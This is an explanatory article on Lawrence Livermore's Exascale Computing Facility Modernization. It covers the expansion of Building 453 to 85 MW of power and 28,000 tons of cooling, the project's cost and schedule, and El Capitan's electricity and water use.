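# The Livermore Exascale Computing Facility Modernization and the power demands of AI-era machines

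## Why Livermore's computing center needed more power, 2004 to 2018

The Exascale Computing Facility Modernization (ECFM) was a construction project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. It raised the electrical capacity of the laboratory's main computing building from 45 to 85 megawatts and its cooling capacity from 10,000 to 28,000 tons. Crews finished the work in 2022, before the arrival of El Capitan, the laboratory's first exascale supercomputer, a machine that can perform at least one quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funded the project.

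The demand for such machines goes back to 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground. Designers had expected to replace each weapon about every 25 years, according to *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, a history by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who each led the laboratory's weapons computing program in turn. After testing stopped, the weapons had to last much longer, and the laboratories had to vouch for them without setting one off. They do this with experiments, data from old tests, and what Adams, Arsenlis and colleagues (2017), in *Campus Capability Plan*, call "a computational surrogate for nuclear testing". Physicists repeat each simulation many times with slightly different inputs to find out how uncertain the answer is, and they want every run in three dimensions and in fine detail. The 2017 planners wanted computers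 100 to 1,000 times more capable than the ones they had, within a few years.

### Units of power and cooling

A building's electrical capacity is the most power its equipment can supply. Peak demand is the most power its users draw at any moment, and average load is the energy they use over a period divided by the length of that period. Suppose a building can supply 45 megawatts (MW), and its computers average 15 MW but peak at 20 MW. The owner can add a machine that draws up to 25 MW, but not one that draws 30 MW, because the building must be able to supply the peak and not just the average.

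A megawatt (MW) is a rate of energy use, so a computer that draws a steady 15 MW uses 360 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy in a day.

Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the building's cooling system has to remove. American engineers measure cooling in tons, a unit that dates from when ice was used for cooling. One ton is the rate at which a ton of ice absorbs heat as it melts over a day, about 3.517 kilowatts, so 1,000 tons of cooling removes about 3.5 MW of heat. NNSA described the finished plant's capacity as enough to melt 28,000 tons of ice daily.

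Cooling uses electricity too. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so the ideal is 1.0. If the computers use 10 MWh and pumps, fans and electrical losses take another 1 MWh, the PUE is 1.1.

### Building 453 before the project

McCoy and colleagues recount that in 1997, McCoy and the computer architect Mark Seager used a whiteboard and Seager's wristwatch calculator to estimate what a long-term computing center would need. They wanted room for two of the machines they expected in 2004, each able to do 100 trillion calculations per second, and estimated that the pair would draw about 15 MW. Because they did not much trust that number, they insisted on a site with no close neighbors and few buried pipes, beside a parking lot that could one day hold a substation. They left the word "expandable" out of the formal requirements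 because they feared that government reviewers would delay or cancel the project.

Even a tenth of that power seemed outlandish at the time. Anna Maria Bailey, then an electrical engineer on the laboratory's main substation, told LLNL that she once hung up on Seager when he called to demand 1.5 to 3 MW for a supercomputer within a few months. Bailey later managed the ECFM project.

The Terascale Simulation Facility, now called Building 453, opened in 2004 with 48,000 square feet of computer floor. Chris DePrater, a systems engineer who has worked there since it opened, put its initial capacity at 12 MW and 6,800 tons of cooling in a talk that Moss covered in *Cooling El Capitan*. A 2004 laboratory slide lists 10 MW for computers, expandable to 15 MW, so DePrater's figure probably includes more than the machines. Two large IBM machines, Purple and Blue Gene/L, went in at almost the same time,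 and Purple alone used 7.5 MW including its cooling, according to McCoy and colleagues.

Capacity then rose with each generation of machines. LLNL's 2012 fact sheet *Terascale Simulation Facility* lists 30 MW of machine power and 7,200 tons of cooling. By 2017 the building had reached 45 MW and 10,000 tons, and staff were preparing it for Sierra, the last big machine before exascale. That preparation had a budget of $9.5 million, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2019 Volume 1* (2018), part of its annual request to Congress. DePrater said the building had been "in constant construction" since it opened.

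### From air to water

Building 453 at first cooled its computers mostly with air. Thirty air handlers, each rated at 88,000 cubic feet per minute, together pushed close to 2.7 million cubic feet through the computer rooms every minute. Engineers later altered the building so that it could draw in outside air, which needed less chilling. Forell Elsesser's *LLNL, Building 453 Terascale Simulation Facility* puts the savings in operating costs at millions of dollars. Air cooling was still limited, however, because a given volume of air carries very little heat.

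Water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. LLNL rated the water cooling loop it installed for Sequoia, its flagship machine of 2012, at 3,600 gallons per minute and 9.6 MW of heat, which means the water would warm by about 10 °C as it passed through. Removing that much heat from one computer with air that warmed by the same 10 °C would take a flow of about 1.7 million cubic feet per minute, more than half of what all the building's air handlers could move.

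Manufacturers were packing more processors into each rack, which made air cooling even harder because air has to get through the rack, whereas a pipe can bring water close to the chips. In *Ten Year Site Plan*, Adams, Ainsworth and colleagues (2015) expected exascale racks to need substantially more power and heat removal, and to put extreme loads on the floor. The Department of Energy later planned for racks of up to 7,500 pounds.

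By the time of DePrater's talk, the laboratory had removed four of the thirty air handlers and was removing four more, using the space for power and water equipment. He put the airflow at under 2 million cubic feet per minute, which fits the 22 handlers that would remain. He expected air to still do 10 to 20 percent of the cooling. On a 40 MW machine, air would then remove 4 to 8 MW of heat, as much as all of Purple produced.

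Water cooling was also expected to reduce the overhead. DePrater gave the building's PUE as 1.1 to 1.2 and said that for exascale "we're going after 1.02". For computers drawing 40 MW, that would cut the power spent on everything else from between 4 and 8 MW to 0.8 MW. The laboratory planned to supply its machines with water at 2 to 32 °C. At the warm end, cooling towers can remove most of the heat by evaporation, without power-hungry chillers. The 1.02 target was more ambitious than the project's formal requirement, which was a PUE of 1.08, with a goal of 1.05.

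### Heat against electricity

Capacity figures for Building 453 usually come as a pair, megawatts for electricity and tons for cooling, which makes it hard to see how the two compare. In a common unit they look like this:

| Date | Electrical capacity | Cooling capacity | Heat that cooling can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12 MW | 6,800 tons | 24 MW |
| 2012 | 30 MW | 7,200 tons, plus Sequoia's 9.6 MW loop | 25 MW, or 35 MW with the loop |
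| 2017 | 45 MW | 10,000 tons | 35 MW |
| After ECFM | 85 MW | 28,000 tons | 98 MW |

When the building opened, it had about twice the cooling its power supply could require. Over the next 13 years, electrical capacity nearly quadrupled while cooling grew by less than half. By 2017 the building could supply computers with 45 MW but remove only around 35 MW of heat. On these figures, it could have powered a single 40 MW machine but not cooled it.

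Cooling was probably a tighter limit than power, though this is not certain. The 45 MW may include power for pumps, fans and offices, but at a PUE of 1.2 the computers could still have drawn 37.5 MW, slightly more than the cooling could handle. A bigger uncertainty is whether the 10,000 tons of cooling includes Sequoia's separate loop. If it does not, total cooling was about 45 MW, equal to the power limit. It more likely does, because 7,200 tons of chillers and 9.6 MW of loop cooling add up to almost exactly 10,000 tons. It is also not clear how much heat the outside air removed, or whether either figure counted spare units. All these figures are capacities rather than the machines' peak demand, so they cannot show how close the building came to either limit.

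### How the requirement became 85 megawatts

By 2014 Bailey and the other facility managers had concluded that Building 453 could not hold two exascale machines at once, according to McCoy and colleagues. In the 2015 site plan, which still relied on rough estimates, Adams and colleagues expected one exascale system in 2023. The national exascale program wanted such a machine to draw no more than 20 MW. Adams and colleagues called that goal "far from certain", so they added 50 percent and planned on about 30 MW per system. Two such machines would need 60 MW, well over the 45 MW that Building 453 could supply. They had not yet decided whether to upgrade it or put up a new building.

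To firm up the estimate, the staff "polled the major vendors," DePrater said, about the weight, cooling and power demand of the laboratory's next two flagship machines. In the 2017 plan, Adams and colleagues scheduled the first for 2022, with full production a year later, and the second for 2028. The laboratory used the vendors' projections to set a requirement of 85 MW and an objective of 110 MW. Floors had to bear 315 pounds per square foot, and ideally 500.

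Neither the vendors' individual answers nor the calculation that produced the 85 MW figure is public. The specifications for El Capitan limited the machine and its peripherals to 40 MW. The hope was for 20 MW, but McCoy and colleagues recall being "pretty sure" that the real figure would tend toward 40. The planners may have allowed 80 MW for two such machines and 5 MW for everything smaller. Or they may have kept the existing 45 MW and added 40 MW for one more machine, which matches the Department of Energy's description of the project as an additional 40 MW for high-performance computing. Either way, the allowance per machine had risen by about a third since 2015. Expectations elsewhere varied even more widely. Moss listed the planned exascale machines at two other national laboratories at about 13 MW and about 40 MW.

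The center had to plan for running two flagship computers at once because replacing one takes so long. A new machine needs roughly a year to install and bring into service, and the weapons program cannot do without simulations in the meantime. McCoy and colleagues put the overlap at about 18 months. Under the old limit, a new 40 MW machine would have left 5 MW for the one it was replacing, less than Purple had used more than a decade earlier. Power would therefore have run short with the first exascale machine, while Sierra was still running, and a successor to El Capitan would have made the shortage far worse. When Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, dedicated the finished project in June 2022, she said in remarks published by LLNL that the laboratory could now add a second exascale system "without having to turn off El Capitan first".

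McCoy and colleagues give another reason. NNSA divides its largest computers between LLNL and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. If it ever chose, or were forced, to put them at one site, two machines of different designs might have to run side by side for years. Throttling the older machine could in principle handle an 18-month overlap, but not a merger of the two sites. The possibility of a merger is therefore a stronger argument for building the full 85 MW, although nothing suggests that NNSA was planning one.

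The cooling requirement is less certain than the electrical one. In 2017 Adams and colleagues described an increase from 10,000 to 18,000 tons, while DePrater gave a figure of 28,000. The Department of Energy set a target of 18,000 tons but described the work as adding 13,700. A total of 18,000 tons would remove only 63 MW of heat, much too little for 85 MW of computers, so 18,000 is more likely the size of the new plant alone. Burns & McDonnell, the project's design firm, also describes it that way in *Increasing reliability for federal government high performance computing operation*. Added to the existing 10,000 tons, it gives DePrater's 28,000. Adding only 13,700 tons would have brought the building to about 83 MW of heat removal, slightly less than the new power supply, with nothing in reserve.

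NNSA formally approved the need for the project on April 28, 2017. By the March 2018 budget request, the planner's estimate of 85 MW had become one of the minimum results the builders had to deliver before the department would accept the project as complete.

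## Building the new power and cooling supply, 2018 to 2022

To bring another 40 MW into Building 453, the laboratory needed a new high-voltage line, a substation beside the building and a cooling plant next to the substation. In November 2018 it gave the design work to Burns & McDonnell, an engineering firm in Kansas City, Missouri. Most of the new equipment stands outdoors on a tight site. Crews first had to remove light poles and some buildings there, and reroute utilities.

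### From the transmission line to the computer room

The laboratory's call for builders, reproduced in HigherGov's *Exascale Computer Facility Modernization* (2019), describes the electricity's route. It arrives at 115,000 volts (115 kV) on an extension of an existing line. Transformers in the new substation lower the voltage to 13.8 kV, and cables carry the power through underground ducts to unit substations in a mechanical room on the building's first floor. Each unit substation combines a transformer and its switches in one assembly and lowers the voltage again to a level the equipment can use.

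The voltage comes down in stages so that very large currents flow only over the last short stretch. In a three-phase supply, the kind that utilities provide, the current is the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of three. Delivering 40 MW therefore takes about 200 amperes at 115 kV, 1,700 amperes at 13.8 kV, and 48,000 amperes at 480 volts, a common supply voltage for large American computers. The heat wasted in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the same wire carrying the same power would lose about 70 times as much at 13.8 kV as at 115 kV. High voltage therefore reduces losses, but 115 kV needs wide air gaps and bulky insulation that would be impractical inside a computer building. Dropping straight to 480 volts in the yard would require running very large copper conductors into the building, whereas cables at 13.8 kV fit in ducts.

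Burns & McDonnell ran the new 115 kV line about 3,000 feet to the substation, with parallel feeds on a single set of poles. If one feed fails, the other can keep the computing center running. The second feed offers less protection if a fire or vehicle brings down a pole, because each pole carries both feeds, and none if the regional grid fails.

The substation has two transformers, each with ratings of 40, 50 and 60 MW. Three ratings usually mean that a transformer can carry more when its fans are running. Even at the lowest rating, one transformer could carry the whole 40 MW addition, so the second probably serves as a spare and allows for growth. LLNL also lists air switches, which isolate a section of line so crews can work on it, and enclosures for the relays that detect faults and signal the switchgear to cut the power.

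For demand above 85 MW, the 2017 plan, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Cooling exascale*, called for tap changers on the transformers as "inexpensive contingency planning". A tap changer keeps a transformer's output voltage steady as the load grows by altering the ratio between its windings. A range of "85–110 MW" for the project most likely combines the 85 MW requirement with the plan's higher objective. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Final Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement*, published in November 2023, lists the project under a slightly different name, "Exascale Complex Facility Modernization".

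### From the computer to the air

Heat leaves the building through three separate liquid loops. The first runs through the computer and transfers its heat to the second, the building's own water, inside a cooling distribution unit, which is a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. Some older machines at Livermore used the building's water directly, but DePrater said that manufacturers increasingly "want to be in control of what water touches their stuff."

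The building's water then flows through stainless steel pipes 30 inches across to the plant outside. There, its heat passes through thin metal plates to the third body of water, which releases the heat by evaporation in the cooling tower. The tower is open to the air, so its water picks up dust, and minerals build up as it evaporates. The plates keep the dust and minerals out of the building's closed loop, which has its own fabric filters.

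Every heat exchanger needs a temperature difference, so each extra loop makes the computer run a little warmer. The design allows for this by supplying the building's water at 86 °F (30 °C), near the top of the range the laboratory had planned for. A cooling tower can cool water only to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach in the day's air. Livermore's summers are dry, so the wet-bulb temperature is well below 30 °C and the plant can do without chillers.

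Burns & McDonnell compared 12 ways to remove the heat, using hourly energy estimates and lifetime costs. It recommended a counterflow cooling tower, in which air rises through falling water, made in parts at a factory and assembled on site. The finished tower has six cells and handles 28,000 gallons of water per minute. At that flow, the water cools by about 9 °C when the tower removes the new plant's 18,000 tons (63 MW) of heat.

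The towers, pumps and heat exchangers form six modules, one of them a spare. The spare may explain why two published figures for the added cooling differ. Burns & McDonnell gave 15,100 tons when it announced its contract, but the call for builders two months later gave 18,000. If six equal modules make up the 18,000 tons, five of them provide 15,000. But the firm had not yet done the detailed design when it announced the contract, so 15,100 may have been an early estimate, like the 13,700 tons in the department's budget documents at the time. If the 18,000 tons do include the spare, the old and new plants together can remove about 88 MW of heat with one module out of service, slightly more than the building's full electrical supply.

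The project was originally going to add steel columns and strengthen walls and foundations to hold racks of up to 7,500 pounds. A structural analysis then showed that the building could hold them without this reinforcement, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Justification* (2020).

### Approvals and construction

The Department of Energy takes large construction projects through a series of formal approvals called Critical Decisions. At Critical Decision-0, the department accepts the need for a project, and at Critical Decision-1 it picks an approach and a cost range. Critical Decision-2 sets the baseline, which is the cost, schedule and scope by which the department will judge the project. Critical Decision-3 allows construction to start, and at Critical Decision-4 the department accepts the result. For ECFM, the department combined Critical Decisions 2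 and 3, and approved some purchases ahead of them in a step called Critical Decision-3A.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 28, 2017 | Critical Decision-0 |
| May 29, 2018 | Critical Decision-1, with a range of $57 million to $125 million |
| November 12, 2018 | Burns & McDonnell announces its design contract |
| January 19, 2019 | The laboratory calls for builders |
| May 20, 2019 | Designers finish the final design |
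| June 21, 2019 | Critical Decision-3A |
| December 19, 2019 | Critical Decisions 2 and 3 |
| June 22, 2020 | The laboratory announces the groundbreaking |
| May 5, 2022 | Critical Decision-4 |
| June 8, 2022 | NNSA announces completion |
| June 15, 2022 | Hruby dedicates the project |

The laboratory chose to finish the design before taking bids from builders, and planned to pay a fixed price. It estimated that construction services would cost more than $50 million. Nova Probst, a team of two subsidiaries of the utility contractor Quanta Services, won the job (Simpson, *LLNL Breaks Ground on Exascale Computing Facility Modernization Project*).

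Crews broke ground during the COVID-19 pandemic, which forced the laboratory to cancel the ceremony. Rob Neely, then head of weapons computing, later named wildfires and supply chain disruptions among the project's other difficulties. Early purchasing probably helped with the supply chain disruptions. The Department of Energy's *FY 2020 Congressional Budget Request* (2019) had identified high-voltage transformers, switchgear and protective relays as items that take a long time to make, test and deliver. Approval to order them came about nine months before the pandemic reached full force. The laboratory also bought the cooling towers and their motor drives early and supplied them to the builder.

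Several utility poles needed replacing during the work, and for a time too few were available to keep the project on schedule. Burns & McDonnell got them through its relationship with a nearby utility. Crews also had to plan outages and reroute power with the Western Area Power Administration, the federal agency that sells and transmits electricity from government dams in the western United States.

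Parts of the new supply were in use well before the project formally finished. Bronis de Supinski, the computing center's chief technology officer, told Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023) that staff had been connecting the new supply to early El Capitan test systems since 2021.

LLNL credited the team with finishing nine months ahead of schedule. This is correct against the December 2019 baseline, which put completion between January and March 2023, but that baseline included reserve time that earlier schedules had left out. In its 2018 and 2019 budget requests, the department had expected completion between July and September 2022, which would make the project two to five months early. The first schedule, from 2017, set completion for spring 2021, and the project missed that by about a year. The delay did not hold up El Capitan, which LLNL still expected in 2023.

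### What the project cost

Congress funded ECFM by name, as line-item project 18-D-620. It was the laboratory's first line-item project in more than a decade. Congress provided $3 million for fiscal 2018, $23 million for 2019, $50 million for 2020 and $29.2 million for 2021, a total of $105.2 million for design and construction. The Department of Energy (2021) requested no money for 2022 because the project was fully funded. Planning, start-up and similar costs, which the department counts separately, brought the approved baseline to $111.2 million.

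The baseline was lower than the $125 million estimated in the two previous requests. More than half of the drop came from design, which fell from $15 million to $7.9 million. The construction estimate fell by less than $4 million, even though the floor no longer needed strengthening.

The laboratory usually describes ECFM as a $100 million project that came in $9 million under budget. The final cost was probably about $102 million, because the $9 million is more likely a saving against the $111.2 million baseline, with "$100 million" a round number. The claim about the schedule matches the same baseline, and the department normally measures its projects against their baselines. However, the laboratory's 2023 article says that the project finished "under its $100 million budget". If the saving was against that figure, the final cost was $91 million. Neither NNSA nor LLNL gave an exact final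 figure when they announced the completion.

The project added 40 MW of capacity, so it cost about $2.3 million per megawatt if the total was $91 million, or about $2.6 million if it was $102 million. These figures cover only the expansion of an existing center and exclude Building 453 itself, the 45 MW it already had, and the computers. In February 2020 the Department of Energy put the cost of El Capitan at $620 million, about six times that of the power and cooling project.

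Running costs are also separate. In 2019 the Department of Energy estimated operations and maintenance at $28.1 million a year, or $1.4 billion over an expected life of 50 years. It did not say how much of this was for electricity.

In one respect, the price per megawatt overstates how expensive the project was. The project added 40 MW of electrical capacity but 63 MW of cooling, so part of the money went toward the building's existing cooling shortage.

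### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Two other national laboratories did similar work in these years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee was preparing for Frontier, which became the first American exascale machine. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, workers installed equipment to supply more than 40 MW to the computer room and another 8 MW to the cooling plant. They built a 2.5-mile power line on 84 new poles and put nine 4 MW transformers inside the building.

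Oak Ridge's cooling design was close to Livermore's. It used water at 90 °F (32 °C) and no chillers, which Oak Ridge expected to save more than $1 million a year. The plant could remove 40 MW of heat, with room to expand to 70 MW. The main difference was inside the building, where Oak Ridge had to dismantle an older supercomputer, Titan, and remove more than 430,000 pounds of parts before it could prepare the room. It also laid a new floor for cabinets that weigh 8,000 pounds each, slightly more than the racks Livermore planned for.

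Los Alamos made a much smaller upgrade to prepare for a machine called Crossroads. It added 5,200 tons (18 MW) of cooling with five towers and left its electrical upgrade to a separate $15 million project planned for later. The Next Platform reported that Los Alamos finished the cooling work ten months early and $20 million under budget, and put the original budget at around $100 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with the department's requests, which list the project at $55.8 million in 2019 and $53.8 million in 2020.

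Based on the 2020 figure, Los Alamos budgeted about $10,300 per ton of cooling. If the $20 million saving was against that budget, the final cost was about $6,500 per ton. Livermore's whole project, including the substation, cost $102 million, or about $5,700 per ton. Livermore probably benefited from scale, since its plant was more than three times as large, although differences between the sites could also explain some of the gap.

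## El Capitan's electricity and water use, and the room left for a successor

The first parts of El Capitan reached Livermore in mid-2023, about a year after the ECFM project finished. The 2017 plan had called for installation in 2022 and full production in 2023. The machine entered the world ranking of supercomputers in November 2024, and the laboratory dedicated it on January 9, 2025. Staff moved it to the classified network, where the weapons program works, during the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). El Capitan began its main work about two years later than planned.

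### Power on the benchmark and in daily use

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan first, at 1.809 exaflops (1.809 quintillion calculations per second). El Capitan drew 29.68 MW while running at that speed, which is 35 percent of Building 453's 85 MW, and performed about 61 billion calculations per second for each watt.

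TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June 2026 ranked El Capitan second, with its speed unchanged, behind a Chinese machine called LineShine. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that the order was the same in November 2026. LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflops, but Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) put its power use at about 42.2 MW. LineShine does about 15 percent fewer calculations per watt than El Capitan and would have exceeded the 40 MW limit in El Capitan's specifications.

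The building must be able to supply more than the benchmark load. Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan* lists a peak of 34.8 MW, compared with 30 MW during the benchmark. The page also lists 87 cabinets, which makes the peak exactly 400 kW per cabinet, so it is probably a rated maximum rather than a measurement. A 34.8 MW load would use 41 percent of the building's capacity.

El Capitan's daily power use differs from its use during the 2024 Linpack benchmark run, which lasted 1 hour 45 minutes and consumed about 52 MWh. Linpack keeps nearly all the processors calculating at once, whereas physics simulations spend much more time waiting for data from memory or other processors. Parts of the machine also sit idle between jobs and during maintenance.

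A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, more closely matches how many simulations move data. On that test El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflops, about 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Its power would not have fallen nearly as far, because chips and memory use electricity even while they wait. Ordinary work therefore falls far short of 61 billion calculations per watt, but 29.68 MW is a reasonable guide to the machine's draw on a busy day. Its average draw over a year is probably lower.

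### The electricity forecasts

In December 2021, before El Capitan arrived, the *FY 2022 Site Sustainability Plan* (Adams, Arbelaez-Novak et al., 2021) forecast the laboratory's electricity and water use. Its figures are for federal fiscal years, which begin on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Building 453 electricity (million kWh) | Building 453 average load | Rest of the laboratory (million kWh) | Building 453 cooling tower water (million gallons) |
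|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 210 | 24 MW | 223 | 40 |
| 2023 | 270 | 31 MW | 291 | 100 |
| 2024 | 230 | 26 MW | 286 | 60 |
| 2025 | 230 | 26 MW | 287 | 70 |
| 2026 | 235 | 27 MW | 285 | 80 |
| 2027 | 240 | 27 MW | 285 | 80 |
| 2028 | no forecast | no forecast | no forecast | 200 |

The forecast rise in 2023 is consistent with El Capitan starting up while the older machines were still running, and the forecast drop in 2024 is consistent with their retirement. El Capitan did not run at full scale until fiscal 2025, so the forecast for 2023 was almost certainly too high. The forecasts for later years are harder to judge without metered figures for the building.

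Those forecasts may have been too low. If El Capitan ran at benchmark power all year, it would use 260 million kWh, more than the forecast for the whole building. Assuming 5 MW for smaller machines and a PUE of 1.08, El Capitan would have to average about 20 MW, or two thirds of its benchmark power, for the forecast to hold, which is possible for a machine with a varied workload.

Another explanation is that the line for Building 453 leaves out part of the new load. The forecast for the rest of the laboratory rises by 63 million kWh between 2022 and 2024. The National Ignition Facility, a laser that is the laboratory's other big user of electricity, accounts for only 6 million of that. The plan does not explain the remaining 57 million. If it belonged to the exascale project, Building 453's average load in 2024 would be about 33 MW, slightly more than El Capitan uses at full benchmark power.

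The whole laboratory used 387 million kWh in fiscal 2020 and 356 million in 2021. Planners forecast 516 million for 2024, 45 percent more than in 2021.

### What the electricity costs

Adams and colleagues put the laboratory's electricity price at about $0.05 per kWh in 2021. At that price, Building 453's forecast electricity use would cost $11.5 million to $12 million a year, and running El Capitan constantly at its benchmark power would cost $13 million. At an assumed California price of $0.148 per kWh, the building would cost $34 million to $36 million a year, and running El Capitan that way would cost about $38 million.

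Over a five-year life, running El Capitan at benchmark power would cost $65 million at the laboratory's electricity price, about a tenth of the $620 million that the Department of Energy gave as the machine's cost. At the higher price, it would cost $192 million, close to a third.

The laboratory pays so little because it buys power wholesale, together with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the SLAC accelerator laboratory at Stanford. The Western Area Power Administration buys the power for all three. The agency sells them, at cost, a share of the hydropower from the Central Valley Project, a federal system of dams and canals in California. It buys the rest of their power on the wholesale market, where prices in 2021 were well below those of Pacific Gas and Electric, the local utility.

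The five-cent price is an average and may understate what El Capitan's electricity costs. The three laboratories receive an allocation of hydropower that doesn't grow when a bigger computer is installed, so most of the extra power for El Capitan probably came from the market. In dry years the dams also generate less, which leaves more to buy.

Cheap electricity weakens the financial case for saving energy. Lowering the PUE from the project's requirement of 1.08 to its goal of 1.05 would save about 0.9 MW with El Capitan running at benchmark power. The saving would be worth roughly $390,000 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1.15 million at the higher price. The laboratory had found that many energy-saving projects across the site could not repay their cost within 20 years.

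On-site solar power can meet little of El Capitan's demand. The laboratory's 3.3 MW solar plant generated 6,236 MWh in fiscal 2021, enough to run El Capitan at benchmark power for about nine days. The three laboratories were also seeking a 20-year contract for 10 to 50 MW of solar power from elsewhere. If those panels produced as much per megawatt of capacity as the on-site plant, even 50 MW of them would average only 11 MW.

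### Water for the cooling towers

The cooling tower works by evaporation, so its water use depends on how much electricity the computers use. Evaporating a liter of water takes about 0.68 kWh of heat. If all the computers' heat left by evaporation, each kilowatt-hour they used would evaporate about 1.5 liters, or 0.39 gallons.

Evaporation leaves minerals behind in the tower's water. When they build up to a limit, operators drain some of the water and replace it. Livermore's main supply comes from Hetch Hetchy, San Francisco's reservoir system in the Sierra Nevada, and contains so few minerals that they can reach 20 times their original concentration before operators have to drain any water. Replacing the drained water adds only about 5 percent to the amount lost to evaporation, for a total of 0.41 gallons per kilowatt-hour. The laboratory had been using groundwater until August 2020, and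 Adams and colleagues credited the switch back to Hetch Hetchy with cutting its towers' water use by 17 percent.

By this estimate, El Capitan would need about 107 million gallons of water a year if it ran constantly at benchmark power, or 40 percent of what the whole Livermore site used in 2019. Actual use should be lower because the machine draws less power on average and some of the heat leaves by warming the air. The 2021 forecasts for 2024 to 2027 work out to between 0.26 and 0.34 gallons per kilowatt-hour. Other cooling plants on the site may have been expected to remove some of the building's heat, which would also lower the figure for the building's own tower.

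The forecast shows the tower's water use rising from 80 million gallons in 2027 to 200 million in 2028. At 0.41 gallons per kilowatt-hour, the 2028 figure implies an average building load of at least 55 MW, which is more than one El Capitan can draw. The 2017 plan scheduled a second exascale machine for 2028, so the planners in 2021 were probably still expecting the two to run side by side. The forecast for the whole site is less convincing, because it rises by only 53 million gallons. All other water use would have to fall by a total of 67 million gallons, and the plan includes no explanation for such a drop.

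The National Nuclear Security Administration's November 2023 environmental statement compares two scenarios for the laboratory up to 2035. The first, the "No-Action Alternative", still includes ECFM and other projects already approved through 2022. The second adds about 75 new construction projects. The main site and Site 300, the laboratory's explosives test site, together used 281 million gallons of water in 2019. Their annual use would rise to 400 million gallons under the No-Action Alternative and 503 million with the new projects.

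The main site's supply system could handle this, since its capacity is 1,051 million gallons a year. But NNSA's *Record of Decision for the Final Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2024), which adopted the larger plan, acknowledged that any increase in the laboratory's water use would add to the region's supply problems.

The larger plan includes a pipeline to bring treated wastewater from the city of Livermore to the cooling towers. It would replace about 200 million gallons of drinking water a year, the same amount that Building 453 is forecast to use in 2028. If the forecast for the main site does not already account for the pipeline, the site's drinking water use in 2035 would fall from 482 million gallons to about 282 million, close to the 267 million it used in 2019.

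The laboratory estimated NNSA's share of the pipeline's cost at $18 million and the savings at $610,000 a year, so recovering the money would take almost 30 years. The stronger argument for the pipeline is that it would give the laboratory a second source of water in a drought. However, treated wastewater usually contains more minerals than Hetch Hetchy water, so operators would have to drain the towers more often. If they had to drain them when the minerals reached 5 times their original concentration instead of 20, the towers would need about 19 percent more water to remove the same heat.

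### One building and the whole site

The environmental statement also puts the main site's peak demand at 63.6 MW in 2019, 65.5 MW under the existing plans, and 81.9 MW by 2035 with the new projects. Building 453's equipment alone can deliver 85 MW, which is more than the projected peak for the whole site because planners did not expect the building to use its full capacity. El Capitan uses well under half of that capacity, and much of the rest is intended for a future machine.

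The forecast of 65.5 MW looks low, however. El Capitan draws about 32 MW on the benchmark, including cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.08. For the site's peak to rise by only 1.9 MW, retiring older machines would have to free about 30 MW. But the 2021 plan put the average load of everything in Building 453 at 24 MW in 2022, before El Capitan was installed. The statement's energy forecast also implies a larger increase, since it adds 73 million kWh a year, or an average of 8 MW.

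The larger forecast, 81.9 MW, does not seem to allow for two flagship machines at full power. El Capitan at its rated peak and a 40 MW successor would together draw about 81 MW with cooling, leaving about 1 MW for the rest of the laboratory. The annual energy forecast for the main site, 535 million kWh, also leaves little room, since a building that averaged 55 MW would use more than 480 million kWh. The electricity planners appear not to have counted a second machine, though the water planners appear to have. If a successor did run beside El Capitan, NNSA might have to revisit its analysis, as it did in 2011 for an earlier environmental statement.

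Sudden changes in demand are a separate concern, because a large job on El Capitan can start or stop within seconds. The machine's benchmark power is nearly half of the whole site's peak demand in 2019, so the supplier then has to match a swing of many megawatts. It is not clear whether these swings have ever limited what the laboratory runs.

### Room for the next machine

A successor might come around 2028, the date given in the 2017 plan. If it is delayed by as much as El Capitan was, it would enter service around 2030. The vendors' projections of its power demand are not public, so the best available assumption is that it will also have a 40 MW limit.

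Whether that fits comfortably depends on whether the 85 MW must cover cooling and electrical losses as well as the computers. The table uses El Capitan's rated peak and a PUE of 1.08.

| | If the 85 MW is for computers only | If it also covers cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 34.8 MW | 37.6 MW |
| Successor | 40.0 MW | 43.2 MW |
| Left for smaller systems | 10.2 MW | 4.2 MW |

The building therefore has enough power for two flagship machines in both cases, but not for all the systems it held before El Capitan as well, whose average load the 2021 plan put at 24 MW. The laboratory would have to retire most of those older systems first. Cooling should not be the limit, since the old and new cooling plants together can remove about 98 MW of heat.

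At El Capitan's efficiency, a successor using its full 40 MW allowance would reach 2.4 exaflops, only about a third more than El Capitan. To be ten times as fast as El Capitan within that allowance, it would need to do roughly 450 billion calculations per second per watt on the same benchmark, more than seven times as many as El Capitan does.

The site's power supply could become a tighter limit than the building's. The environmental statement lists a capacity of 125 MW for the main site in 2019. If Building 453 drew its full 85 MW, 40 MW would remain for the rest of the laboratory. The 2021 plan projected that the rest would average about 33 MW from 2024 on. In 2019 the site's peak was 38 percent above its average. If the rest of the laboratory varied as much, it would peak at about 45 MW, 5 MW more than the site could supply. This is a rough estimate, and the new substation may have raised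 the site's capacity since 2019. But the 2017 plan's objective of 110 MW for the building would leave only 15 MW of the 125 MW for everything else, so reaching it would almost certainly require more power for the whole site.

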